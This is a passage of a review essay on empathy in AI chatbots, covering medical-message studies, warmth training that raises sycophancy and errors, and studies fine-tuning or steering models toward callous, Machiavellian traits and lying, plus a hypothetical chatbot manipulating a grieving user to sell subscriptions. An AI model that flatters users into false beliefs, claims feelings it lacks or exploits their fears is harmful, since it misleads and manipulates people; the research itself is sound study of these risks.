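The chatbot's and physicians' replies differed most in haste and much less in explicit sympathy. The researchers then grouped the features and tested which groups predicted readers' empathy ratings. Two groups predicted the ratings of the chatbot's replies. One was relationship-oriented and included validation and reassurance, and the other consisted of an unhurried manner and collaborative language. For the physicians' replies, haste belonged to the relationship-oriented group, which again predicted the ratings. The groups explained 62% of the variation in ratings of the physicians' replies but only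 22% for the chatbot's.

Wenger and colleagues found similar evidence. Participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had, and replies that seemed more effortful also seemed more empathetic. Participants may have been answering as if the AI were a person, as the researchers acknowledge, or they may simply have been describing how thorough the text was.

Heavy workloads are an obvious cause of hasty replies. In Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic*, the family physician Tim Burdick describes days that start at 7 a.m. and patient messages that can reach about 500 a week and keep physicians like him working until 9:30 p.m. A reply written at that hour will probably look rushed, however much the doctor cares about the patient.

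*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), which Burdick co-wrote, gives some idea of what clinicians write in better conditions. The study used patient messages from one hospital system, along with summaries of the patients' records. For two of the three sets of messages, the researchers paid clinicians to write replies without the usual time pressure, guided by a list of elements that included empathy. The third set contained replies that clinicians had sent to patients. Across the three sets, 85% of the clinicians' replies contained an empathetic element, compared with 94% of the drafts from language models given minimal instructions. These figures come from a classifier that records only whether a reply contains such an element, which is a less demanding test than rating how empathetic the reply is. Still, the gap is much smaller than the one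 between 45.1% and 4.6%.

### Practical help and missing questions

A reply can also feel supportive because it is useful. Articles from the University of Manchester and Durham University (2026), both titled *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support*, describe five joint studies with 1,233 participants. The researchers compared messages from ordinary people with those from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in everyday situations, such as missing a promotion or coming home to a messy shared house.

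Digital Trends reports that the chatbots' messages seemed more supportive in situations involving anger or fear, but not sadness. Telling people that their feelings were understandable made little difference by itself. The chatbots' advantage came from more consistently offering practical help, such as a breathing exercise, a next step, or a structured way to rethink the situation. According to the University of Manchester, specific guidance also improved support from humans.

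This is compatible with the finding by Ruben and colleagues that a group of features including validation predicted empathy ratings, because validation may make a reply sound empathetic without doing much to make the reader feel supported. For example, the bereaved woman may well think a chatbot is kind if it opens with condolences, but she can sleep because the slides are finished.

In medicine, though, guidance that comes too soon can be harmful, and the Dartmouth study found that models and clinicians differed most in this area. Seegmiller and colleagues estimated how often replies contained each type of content. The model figures below are averages over three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers.

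| Share of replies containing | Clinicians | Models with minimal instructions | Models trained on the researchers' examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 85% | 94% | 99% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Treatment planning | 19% | 82% | 31% |

In most drafts, the minimally instructed models explained what was probably wrong and what to do about it, but they almost never asked about the patient's symptoms. Connecticut Public's report describes this as over-diagnosis and overtreatment. The paper says only that such behavior can lead to both. It measured how often the drafts contained assessments and plans, but not how many of these were wrong. Clinicians also disagreed widely with one another about when to offer a treatment plan. The lack of questions is harder to excuse, because a doctor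 who hasn't asked where the pain is has less information for explaining it.

The last column shows that this can change without any loss of warmth. After the researchers fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on pairs of better and worse replies, the models asked far more questions and gave far fewer assessments, and nearly every draft still contained empathy. When they instead trained the models directly on clinicians' past replies, empathy also stayed high, at 97%, but questions about symptoms remained at 2%. The models' expressed empathy was therefore a poor indicator of whether they would try to find out what was wrong.

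Follow-up questions are one way clinicians learn what a patient is worried about, and comparisons of single replies tend to miss them. Ruben and colleagues left out replies that asked for further information because those imply a continuing conversation, which was a reasonable choice for their experiment. But Montemayor and colleagues' patient with the recurring headache needs a follow-up question more than a well-phrased paragraph.

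Howcroft and colleagues propose that the clinician write the substance of the reply and the model adjust its tone, which fits these results. Usually, the model drafts and the clinician corrects. The proposed arrangement leaves the decision about what to ask with someone who has examined the patient, but it would save less time because a doctor with 500 messages would still have to write 500 replies.

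### Newer models and actual patients

Newer models also do well on this kind of test, so the age of the models in the older studies matters less. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with replies from Reddit users tagged as physicians. Both models received fewer negative ratings for empathy than the physicians did. But GPT-5 received more than Gemini, so a recent model isn't necessarily warm. The comparison has the same weakness as the 2023 study, since its physicians were also writing to strangers on Reddit.

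*Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) tested GPT-5 and a Claude model with and without a request for empathy. The request increased caring language and reduced disapproving or corrective language, but left the meaning of the replies much the same. The models' ordinary replies were harder to read than the physicians', and the request made them easier to read. Experts and patients differed systematically in which replies they preferred, and improvements in how the replies related to the patient appeared mainly in the patients' ratings. A study that uses only clinicians as raters, as the first one did, could therefore reach a different result from one that uses patients.

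Chatbots have still often come out ahead when researchers have asked patients. *AI vs. Physician-Generated Empathic Statements in Cancer*, a September 2026 notice from the Center to Advance Palliative Care, reports that people living with cancer preferred AI-written empathic statements to those of palliative care physicians. The researchers suspected that positive language might be the reason. If so, the result only partly favors the AI statements, because cheerful wording is pleasant to read but can be out of place when the news is bad.

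Randomized trials are better evidence than bystanders' ratings of a text, because researchers can observe what happens to patients. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found no such trials in a search that ended in March 2025. They pooled four studies and found an advantage for AI of 1.02 standard deviations. This doesn't independently confirm the Howcroft review, because the two draw partly on the same research.

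Howcroft and colleagues include one randomized trial set at the reception desk of a Chinese hospital. Patients spoke aloud, software turned their words into text for GPT-3.5, and the patients heard the answer as speech. The empathy advantage over nurses working alone was 0.79. But a human checked the model's output and the raters read only a transcript, so the trial tested a nurse and a model working together, and it didn't test tone of voice. Howcroft and colleagues recommend trials by telephone, which accounts for 26% of appointments with British general practitioners. Over the phone, a pause or a hurried tone can change how a sentence comes across, and a longer answer may be tiresome.

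### Which component the raters scored

The studies in the Howcroft review all report empathy ratings, but their raters answered different questions. The wording of some questions matches one of the three components quite closely.

| Setting | What the raters judged | Closest component | Chatbot's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit medical questions | Empathy or bedside manner | None in particular | 1.91 |
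| Thyroid disease | Compassion of the response | Compassion | 1.42 |
| Mental health | Empathic concern | Compassion | 0.97 |
| Hospital reception | Consideration for the patient's perspective | Cognitive empathy | 0.79 |
| Lupus | Conveying understanding and care | Cognitive empathy and compassion | 0.23 |
| Cancer | Cognitive and emotional empathy, scored separately | Cognitive and affective empathy | Not pooled |

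In the cancer study, raters gave three chatbots, including GPT-3.5, higher scores than oncologists on a scale that covered emotional empathy. If the scale measured shared feeling, these scores would mean that GPT-3.5 felt more of the patients' fear than the oncologists did. The raters were much more likely scoring emotional language, because the replies gave them nothing else to judge. The table therefore doesn't show that chatbots beat clinicians on every component of empathy.

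Raters also don't seem to distinguish between the components of empathy. In the experiments by Wenger and colleagues, participants separately rated how empathetic, compassionate and caring each reply was, and the three ratings were so closely correlated that the researchers averaged them into one score. Ruben and colleagues found that empathy ratings also correlated with ratings of trust, liking, the quality of the information and the overall goodness of the reply, although nobody had checked whether the information was correct. The empathy ratings in these studies may therefore partly reflect a general impression that a reply is good.

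A high rating shows that a reply sounds understanding, which isn't enough to show cognitive empathy, the ability to understand someone. Ruben and colleagues print an exchange in which a 28-year-old writes in panic because he may have an untreated narrowing of the aorta and has read that people with it live to 35 on average. ChatGPT tells him that his anxiety is understandable, explains the condition, and suggests that he might talk to a mental health professional. The physician, in a less polished reply, addresses his specific fear by telling him that the figure describes people who never get treatment. ChatGPT doesn't mention this, and its sympathetic sentences would suit almost any worried person on the forum.

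Compassion is even harder to judge from a text, because the same words are weaker evidence of it when a machine writes them. A doctor who writes a long, patient reply at 9 p.m. gives up part of her evening, which is some reason to think she cares about the reader's welfare. In the earlier model, her effort is evidence of a positive w. A chatbot gives up nothing comparable by writing 186 words instead of 77, so the length of its reply is evidence only that someone trained or instructed it to write at length. Length is an unreliable sign of a doctor's compassion too, since a tired doctor may care a great deal and still write a terse reply.

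Howcroft and colleagues conclude that text-based chatbots are unlikely to harm patients through a lack of empathy. The ratings support this only for tone. A system that has no concern for a patient's wellbeing can still harm her, even if raters score all its messages highly. Training on such ratings will produce more of the wording that raters like. A test of compassion would need cases where that wording isn't what is best for the patient, such as when she needs an awkward question about her drinking but a reassuring answer would score higher.

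## Training models to sound empathetic

A developer who wants warmer replies can ask for them in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. She can also fine-tune the model to imitate example replies. A third method is to have a person or another model pick the better of two replies, many times over, and train the model to write more like the preferred ones. All three methods change expressed empathy.

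### A worked example

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined the three methods in *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* to transfer the empathetic style of large models to ones small enough to run on a phone. They began with an existing set of 2,000 short situations, each with one human reply and four from language models. Human raters had scored every reply as bad (1), okay (2) or good (3).

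In one situation, a bag splits outside a Taco Bell and the food falls on the ground. The human reply, which begins "NOT THE TACOS!!!!", scored 1. The reply from the model Mixtral said it was so sorry, added "I've been there too", and asked whether it could help get a new taco. It scored 3, even though the model has never had that experience and cannot get anyone a taco.

When the human's and the model's replies both scored 3, the researchers used both as examples to imitate. When the human's reply scored 1 or 2 and the model's scored 3, they used the two as a preference pair, with the model's reply marked as preferred. Under this rule, the taco exchange would train a small model to prefer a false claim of shared experience over a stranger's joke.

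For the pairs, the researchers used direct preference optimization. Given a winning reply A and a losing reply B, this method increases the margin

log[p(A) / p₀(A)] − log[p(B) / p₀(B)]

where p is the probability that the model now gives to a reply and p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage of training. The formula contains only the probabilities of two pieces of text. Training of this kind might happen to change w, the weight a system gives to the other person's welfare, but nothing in the formula measures it.

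To get better examples, Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4o to improve an initial reply written by either a human or GPT-4o itself. In a basic prompt, they asked only for a more empathetic reply. In other prompts, they named and defined a component of empathy: cognitive empathy as understanding another person's thoughts, beliefs and intentions, affective empathy as feeling what the other person feels, and compassionate empathy as also being moved to help. The table gives the percentage of test dialogues in which GPT-4o judged a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B more empathetic than the original Llama.

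| What the prompt asked GPT-4o to improve | Starting from human replies | Starting from GPT-4o's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy in general | 64.8% | 73.6% |
| Cognitive empathy | 80.4% | 80.8% |
| Affective empathy | 76.8% | 85.2% |
| Compassionate empathy | 75.6% | 81.6% |
| All three at once | 77.6% | 92.8% |
| All three, one after another | 71.2% | 70.8% |
| Whichever the reply lacked most | 78.8% | 89.6% |

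Most of the specific prompts clearly beat the basic one, but the differences between the three components are less certain. Every percentage is a multiple of 0.4, which suggests the test used 250 dialogues, and with that few, a gap of four or five points could easily be due to chance.

No human rated the results, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge, and GPT-4o was judging a model trained on GPT-4o's own writing. Automatic judges have some value. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o agreed with human raters 78% of the time about which of two replies was more empathetic, but those raters were not the people receiving the replies. In *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), 109 office workers rated a chatbot's replies to their own messages across 695 conversations, and a language model's estimates correlated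 with the workers' ratings at only 0.37. A single poor reply also lowered the rating of a whole conversation, which a test on single replies cannot detect.

The prompt for affective empathy defines it as experiencing another person's emotions, but GPT-4o can only respond by rewriting a short reply, and the small model receives only the new wording. The rise from 73.6% to 85.2% is no evidence that Llama shares anyone's emotions. Suh and colleagues explicitly define an AI system's affective understanding by whether users perceive that it has recognised their feelings, and they treat whether it shares those feelings as irrelevant. The prompt for compassion has the same limit, since it rewards offers of help whether or not any help follows.

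### Whether the expression is enough

Some psychologists, including Paul Bloom, who has written a book against empathy, think that wording alone can do a lot of good. Their paper, *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron et al., 2024), sets aside whether a machine can have empathy and considers how its expressions of empathy affect the people who receive them. They argue that human welfare could improve if more people feel heard and cared for.

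Part of their case is that people avoid empathizing with strangers, get worn out and favor their own group, and ChatGPT did none of this when Inzlicht and colleagues tried it. *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, from the Association for Psychological Science, also describes an "AI advantage" that includes being able to text a chatbot at 2 a.m., when the bereaved woman's friends would be asleep.

People also seem to benefit even when they know the empathy is simulated. Inzlicht and colleagues compare this to caring about a character in a television series. When they wrote, the companion app Replika had two million users, some of whom regarded their chatbot as a boyfriend or girlfriend. People often tell virtual agents things they would hide from a person, because they worry less about being judged. In one experiment, participants felt as good after confiding in a chatbot as after confiding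 in a human.

The argument from tirelessness is sound. The claim of impartiality is weaker, because it rests on informal prompting of one chatbot, and the research on demographic groups that Kumar and colleagues cite is evidence against it. The studies of confiding date from 2014 and 2018, before chatbots of this kind existed. Inzlicht and colleagues also consider it dishonest to hide the source of the empathy. They warn that people who get used to limitless sympathy may find their friends' sympathy disappointing or become less able to sympathize themselves, and that a chatbot that supports everyone unconditionally may support someone's wish to exploit a partner.

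The psychologist Anat Perry objects that people value human empathy because the listener invests time and effort in it. The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026) quotes her as saying that "Empathy is hard work." In *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026), she argues that people treat empathy as a sign of how someone will behave later. A friend who gives up her evening to listen will probably also come to a family funeral, since someone who didn't care would be less likely to give up the evening. A chatbot can send the same sympathetic words to a million people at once, so those words are a much weaker sign of how it will behave later.

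Several experiments support her. According to the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply when a chatbot would have answered at once. They also felt less positive about a human's reply if they suspected that AI had helped to write it. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes another experiment, in which researchers had an AI write replies that each emphasised one component of empathy and varied whether readers thought a human had written them. Replies that expressed shared feeling or a wish to help seemed more empathetic when attributed to a human, but the attribution made almost no difference for replies that expressed understanding.

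That last result suggests that users will accept a machine's understanding of their situation but discount its claims to feel or care, so a developer would lose little by training a model to show that it has understood and to leave out phrases like "I've been there too".

Perry's argument also allows a machine to earn trust through its behavior. If empathy matters because it predicts how someone will act, a long record of acting in users' interests would predict that too, even if it took the machine no effort. If a chatbot had told many users to close the app and go to bed, even though its developer would have gained from longer use, that record would give people a reason to rely on it that kinder wording would not.

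Shteynberg and colleagues asked in the title of a 2024 article, *Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?* Three of them, Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, had already made the attunement objection to AI in medicine. The answer depends partly on what a user relies on the AI for. If the bereaved woman wants help putting her thoughts in order, she gets it. If she returns every night because she believes that someone cares whether she is all right, she is mistaken about something important to her, even if she feels better each time.

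In *The compassion illusion*, K. G. and Joseph (2025) mainly argue that users confuse having their emotions recognised with having someone share them. They expect that, over time, people will lose patience with the hesitations and silences of real friends, see less of them, and grow numb from constant messages of concern. Their article is an opinion piece, and parts of it are overconfident. They write that machines "never misinterpret", although the models that Lv and colleagues tested often misread hidden emotions. They also write that the brain's social circuits do not distinguish between code and consciousness, yet they cite a finding that people rate a supportive message as less sincere once they learn that an AI wrote it.

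The illusion weakens when someone explains it, which is a good reason for disclosure, the first remedy K. G. and Joseph propose. They also propose what they call reflective friction. After comforting a user, a chatbot might ask whether she would like to talk to a friend or a counsellor. This would be easy to try. Disclosure wouldn't resolve their worry about friendships, though, because a person can know she is talking to software and still stop calling her sister.

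A long trial could test most of these claims. Researchers could recruit people who are lonely or recently bereaved, tell them what they are talking to, and randomly assign them to a warm chatbot, an equally useful chatbot with plain wording, a human volunteer or a waiting list. If Inzlicht and colleagues are right, the warm chatbot should relieve more distress than the plain one. If Perry is right, people should trust the volunteer most, though less if the replies seem to take no effort. K. G. and Joseph's view implies that after six months the users of the warm chatbot would see their friends less and value their sympathy less. No trial can settle whether it is bad in itself to take comfort from something that doesn't care. But if people knew what they were talking to, felt better and kept their friends, that objection would give a developer little reason to change the design.

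### What warmth training does to accuracy

The debate so far assumes that a developer can change a model's tone without changing anything else. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested that assumption on five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to be warmer. According to the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, they instructed GPT-4o to validate the user's feelings and write as if to a trusted friend, but to preserve every factual detail. They then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten replies.

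The researchers asked the original and warm versions of the models factual questions and counted wrong answers. The originals got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the test. On average, the warm models' error rate was higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The article's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, which must describe particular models and conditions, since the averages for all four tests are lower. When asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, one warm model began its answer with "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together," according to the Oxford Internet Institute's (2026) summary of the study.

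The researchers also added sentences to the questions, such as a remark that the user was feeling down or a wrong guess at the answer. Both the original and the warm models made more errors when the user guessed wrong, but the increase was larger for the warm models.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
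| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness made no significant difference by themselves. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief. Researchers call this sycophancy, a broader term for agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of the truth or their interests. The pattern is worrying because a sad person who is mistaken about her medication is just the kind of user a developer would want a warm model for.

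Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever tone it teaches, so the researchers ran a control. They trained Qwen, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Error rates changed by between a 3-point rise and a 13-point fall, and the cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones. Most of the warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and all refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem. The warm replies were shorter, at 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

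The cold control is good evidence that something about the warm replies caused the errors. It is weaker evidence that warmth itself did, because cold replies are also more concise and direct, and directness may help a model contradict people. Asking for warmth in the system prompt, without any training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. All five models date from 2024, and the researchers say that companies with more elaborate training may avoid some of the loss in accuracy. The preprint's title says that warmth training "makes" models less reliable, while the title published in *Nature* in April 2026 says only that it "can reduce accuracy".

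### Why rewarding approval leads to agreement

Many developers train their models on people's ratings of replies, which can easily make the models sycophantic. Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters choose between a reply that gently corrects her and one that agrees. Raters who know the facts choose the correction, and the others choose the agreeing reply because it is more pleasant to read. If 40% know the facts, the agreeing reply wins 60% of the comparisons. A model trained to win as often as possible will then agree every time, rather than 60% of the time, because agreeing always has the better chance of winning. The problem is worse if the raters are the users, since the person with the false belief is the least likely to notice the error.

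In the earlier formula, Û_other estimates how good an action is for the other person. A rating measures how much that person likes the reply when reading it. The two usually match, as they would if the bereaved woman got good slides. They differ when the truth is unwelcome, and training on ratings then favors the more pleasant answer.

This doesn't fully explain the results of Ibrahim and colleagues, because their warmth training used no ratings. They suggest two explanations but tested neither. In human writing, warmth often comes with accommodation, since people soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect a relationship. A model that has learned the two together may produce more of both when a developer trains it to be warmer. Alternatively, raters may have favored warmth over correctness earlier in the models' development, and the warmth training may have strengthened what the models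 had already learned. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality because of sycophancy, so the problem also occurs in deployed products.

### Attempts to keep the warmth

Shi and colleagues dispute that warmth is to blame. They built a larger version of the training set, with 15,870 conversations, and added a comparison that Ibrahim and colleagues had not run, in which they trained the models on ChatGPT's original replies without changing the tone. The table shows how scores changed on three tests that both studies used. Each cell lists the result for the unchanged replies first, then the result for the warm ones.

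| Change in score (percentage points) | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| Common falsehoods | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| Medical questions | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |

Training on the unchanged replies reduced accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between chatty conversations and factual tests. Their explanation is convincing for the models they trained, which all had only about eight billion parameters. It doesn't overturn the earlier result, because Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on much larger models, which mostly stayed as accurate as before. Small models may lose accuracy more easily.

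The new study is also poorly suited to testing whether warmth increases sycophancy. Before any training, its three models already gave the sycophantic answer more than 93% of the time on its sycophancy test, so their rates could not rise much.

The paper's more useful contribution is a way to vary tone with the task. Shi and colleagues assembled 4,803 questions and had GPT-4o answer in a direct tone for mathematics, logic and law, a firm one where a user might want agreement, a professional one for medicine and safety, and a warm one for emotional support. A second version of the dataset used warm replies throughout. One test measured honesty by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts its own beliefs.

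| Honesty score | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 31% | 68% |
| Warm replies throughout | 27% | 22% | 55% |
| Tone matched to the task | 42% | 51% | 62% |

Training on warm replies throughout made all three models less honest. Matching the tone to the task avoided some of that loss and made Qwen more honest than it was at the start. Because both versions used the same questions, this comparison supports Ibrahim and colleagues more than the study's title suggests. However, the models trained on warm replies throughout got the highest empathy scores in 17 of 18 comparisons. Matching the tone also barely changed sycophancy, and those models still gave the sycophantic answer at least 90% of the time.

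Sorting questions by subject works badly when a message covers two subjects. Shi and colleagues tested this by adding emotional remarks to factual questions. The original Llama had received no warmth training, but its accuracy on medical reasoning still fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed upset users to crisis services without answering the question. A distressed user can therefore get a worse answer from an ordinary model too. The bereaved woman's message would also be hard to sort, because she both mentions a death and requests slides.

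Another approach changes the users in the training data. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) trained models on conversations in which disagreeable users receive warm, calming replies. They report that these models complied with fewer harmful requests than models with ordinary warmth training and still sounded warm. The evidence of warmth is thin, because it comes from an automatic score that matched human judgments of empathy in only 31% of the pairs that Shi and colleagues tested. Ibrahim and colleagues used the same score but also had people confirm that their models seemed warmer.

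Shi and colleagues also rewarded one small model directly for empathy, in a single training run. Its empathy improved, but its factual recall and honesty declined. Shi's and Ibrahim's teams both recommend rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but neither has tested this. Ibrahim's team also suggests training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists.

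## Manipulation: understanding feelings without caring

A sycophantic chatbot tells a user what she wants to hear, but one that understands her well could also work out how to get her to do something she would otherwise refuse. This worry applies most directly to a system built with cognitive empathy alone. Someone who knows what a person fears and wants can influence her more easily, whether or not the influence is good for her. If she dreads looking poor, a dishonest salesman can use that fact as easily as a friend who wants to reassure her. So if a system puts little or no weight on her welfare (w at or near zero), it will use its understanding of her to pursue whatever goal it has.

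Suppose the chatbot correctly infers that the bereaved woman is afraid to ask her manager for more time. If it takes her welfare into account, it might offer to draft the request. If its only goal is to sell subscriptions, it might remark that managers remember missed deadlines and offer a paid plan that would finish the slides tonight. Both replies use the same inference, and the chatbot could give the second without any malice.

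An indifferent system won't always manipulate people, because its goal may match their interests. The argument therefore assumes that the system's goal sometimes conflicts with the user's interests, as it easily can in a commercial product. It also assumes that reading someone's feelings greatly increases one's influence over them, and there is little evidence for that.

### The parallel with psychopathy

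The usual human example of understanding without care is psychopathy, a personality pattern that combines callousness with manipulation and impulsive antisocial behaviour. In *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*, Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026) summarise a 2005 review by R. J. R. Blair as showing that people with psychopathic traits respond less to others' distress but can still represent what others think and feel. If so, a person can understand other people's feelings normally and still lack the response that usually discourages hurting them. As Fabes and colleagues report it, the review supports only an intact ability to understand others, not the unusual skill that Montemayor and colleagues attributed to psychopathic patients.

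Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, looked for a similar pattern in 318 people recruited online. They measured psychopathy, narcissism (grandiosity and a sense of entitlement) and Machiavellianism (a strategic, manipulative approach to other people), which psychologists together call the Dark Triad.

Participants also completed a 36-item empathy questionnaire that gives three scores. The cognitive empathy score reflects how well people believe they detect and understand others' emotions. The affective resonance score covers sympathy and concern, so it is closer to compassion than to shared feeling. The affective dissonance score covers reactions opposed to the other person's feeling, such as pleasure at their pain.

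The researchers then used the 277 people with complete data to fit a statistical model that keeps only the measures that help predict each trait. People scored higher on psychopathy if they reported less concern for others and more pleasure at others' pain. Cognitive empathy scores didn't improve the prediction. This fits the idea that callous people understand others about as well as anyone else does, but it doesn't support the popular image of psychopaths as unusually perceptive.

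Cognitive empathy helped predict only narcissism, and on new data that model did worse than guessing the average for everyone. The scores are also self-ratings, and people who consider themselves extraordinary may well overrate how well they read others.

The parallel is weaker still for behaviour. In one task, participants could earn more money by sending another player a false message. Lying helped to predict narcissism, but not psychopathy or Machiavellianism. This suggests that a lack of concern doesn't lead to exploitation in every situation that allows it, though one small game can't show that callous people are honest.

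### Training models to answer like callous people

Lulla and colleagues next tested whether language models could acquire these traits. They fine-tuned seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, on personality questionnaires answered to give the highest possible score for one trait. The Machiavellian set had just 36 items. From one of them, the models learned to strongly agree that "It is wise to flatter important people".

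The researchers then gave the models the empathy questionnaire, the lying task and a set of moral dilemmas. In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act brings a benefit that might justify it. In the other half, the benefit is too small to justify the harm on any common moral view.

| Average result | Before fine-tuning | Machiavellian | Narcissistic | Psychopathic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy (1–5) | 3.62 | 3.63 | 4.16 | 3.84 |
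| Affective dissonance (1–5, low is worse) | 4.64 | 2.39 | 3.17 | 2.89 |
| Endorsed harm with a large benefit | 49.6% | 71.2% | 67.5% | 70.6% |
| Endorsed harm with a small benefit | 22.3% | 54.0% | 40.3% | 50.2% |
| Lies for its own gain, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 |

The fine-tuned models described themselves as much more callous but no less perceptive. Affective resonance, which started at 4.53, also fell, though by less than affective dissonance. The models also endorsed more harm and told more lies. Training on the opposite answers had the opposite effect, lowering the models' average Dark Triad score from 2.73 to 1.89 on a five-point scale.

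Lulla and colleagues stress that the training items contained no explicit instruction to reject empathy. That description fits the Machiavellian set better than the psychopathy set, in which the models learned to strongly disagree that they feel sorry for homeless people or are soft-hearted. The Machiavellian set has no items about enjoying others' suffering, yet it produced the largest change in affective dissonance. The models had probably learned from human writing that such attitudes go together, so training on a few of them brought out the rest.

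The traits are less distinct than the table's columns suggest. Whichever trait the researchers trained, the model scored highest on Machiavellianism. Scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.68 for the psychopathic versions' affective dissonance on a scale only four points wide. The system prompt told the models to simulate personality profiles for psychological research, so the results may show how easily a model takes on a callous role more than how it would behave without being given one.

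### Steering a model towards callousness

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) changed a model's answers through steering, which alters the model's internal activations while it runs instead of retraining it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks those activations down into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable theme.

To find the relevant features, the researchers had Llama-3.3-70B respond to 140 questionnaire items, once in a ruthless persona and once in a kind one. They picked the three features that most distinguished the ruthless responses from the kind ones, labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". They then strengthened these features while the model answered questionnaires with no persona. For comparison, they also instructed the model to be deeply Machiavellian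 without changing the features.

| Average score (1–5) | Normal | Steered | Instructed to be Machiavellian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy | 3.92 | 3.50 | 4.27 |
| Care for others and wish to help | 5.00 | 4.00 | 1.83 |
| Callousness | 1.77 | 3.73 | 5.00 |
| Affective dissonance (high is worse) | 1.25 | 2.33 | 4.42 |
| Antisocial choices in 12 short scenarios | 1.38 | 2.15 | 4.83 |

Steering roughly doubled callousness but lowered cognitive empathy by only 0.42 points. The two papers score affective dissonance in opposite directions, so comparing their scores directly reverses the result. Subtracting the fine-tuning scores from 6 puts both on the same scale, where dissonance rises from 1.36 to 3.61 after Machiavellian fine-tuning and from 1.25 to 2.33 under steering.

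Scores on the 12 scenarios changed by 0.77 points on a five-point scale, which Berg and Lulla report as an effect size of 10.62. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The figure is so high because it is in standard deviations. In a study of people, these reflect how much people differ, but here they reflect how much one model's answers varied over five runs of the same questions, which was hardly at all. By the same calculation, the Machiavellian instruction had an effect size of about 107.

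A more basic problem with both papers is that their cognitive empathy scores come from models rating their own ability to read emotions. As with the Toronto questionnaire, these answers show how a model describes itself. Neither study checked whether the altered models could still infer what someone felt. This matters because when Berg and Lulla steered a model with features found by searching for labels such as "narcissistic", its self-reported Dark Triad traits rose but its choices in the scenarios didn't change. The researchers could have tested understanding directly by giving the callous models stories like those Gandhi and colleagues used.

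The claim in Berg and Lulla's title, that exploitation rose without deception, is also weaker than it looks. Steering made the model more willing to report a colleague's error for personal advantage and to claim credit for a team's work. It had no effect on the model's willingness to let a colleague take the blame for something or to hide a car's defect from a buyer. But it did make the model more willing to let a useful misunderstanding continue and to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner, which most people would also call deception.

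In a separate lying game, the model gave the same answers in every condition, and also when the researchers swapped the payoffs of the two options. Its messages didn't depend on who would gain, so the game couldn't have detected strategic lying and can't confirm that deception hadn't changed. Lulla and colleagues' fine-tuned models did lie more.

These studies support the part of the argument about design. A developer, or someone with access to a developer's model, can make the model's answers much more callous without making it claim to understand feelings any less. The studies don't show that such a model would be good at manipulating people, because none of them tested a model on people.

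### Persuading people

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested influence on people in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed a British policy question by text with a model or a human persuader, without being told which. The researchers measured how much each conversation changed participants' agreement with the persuader's assigned position, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

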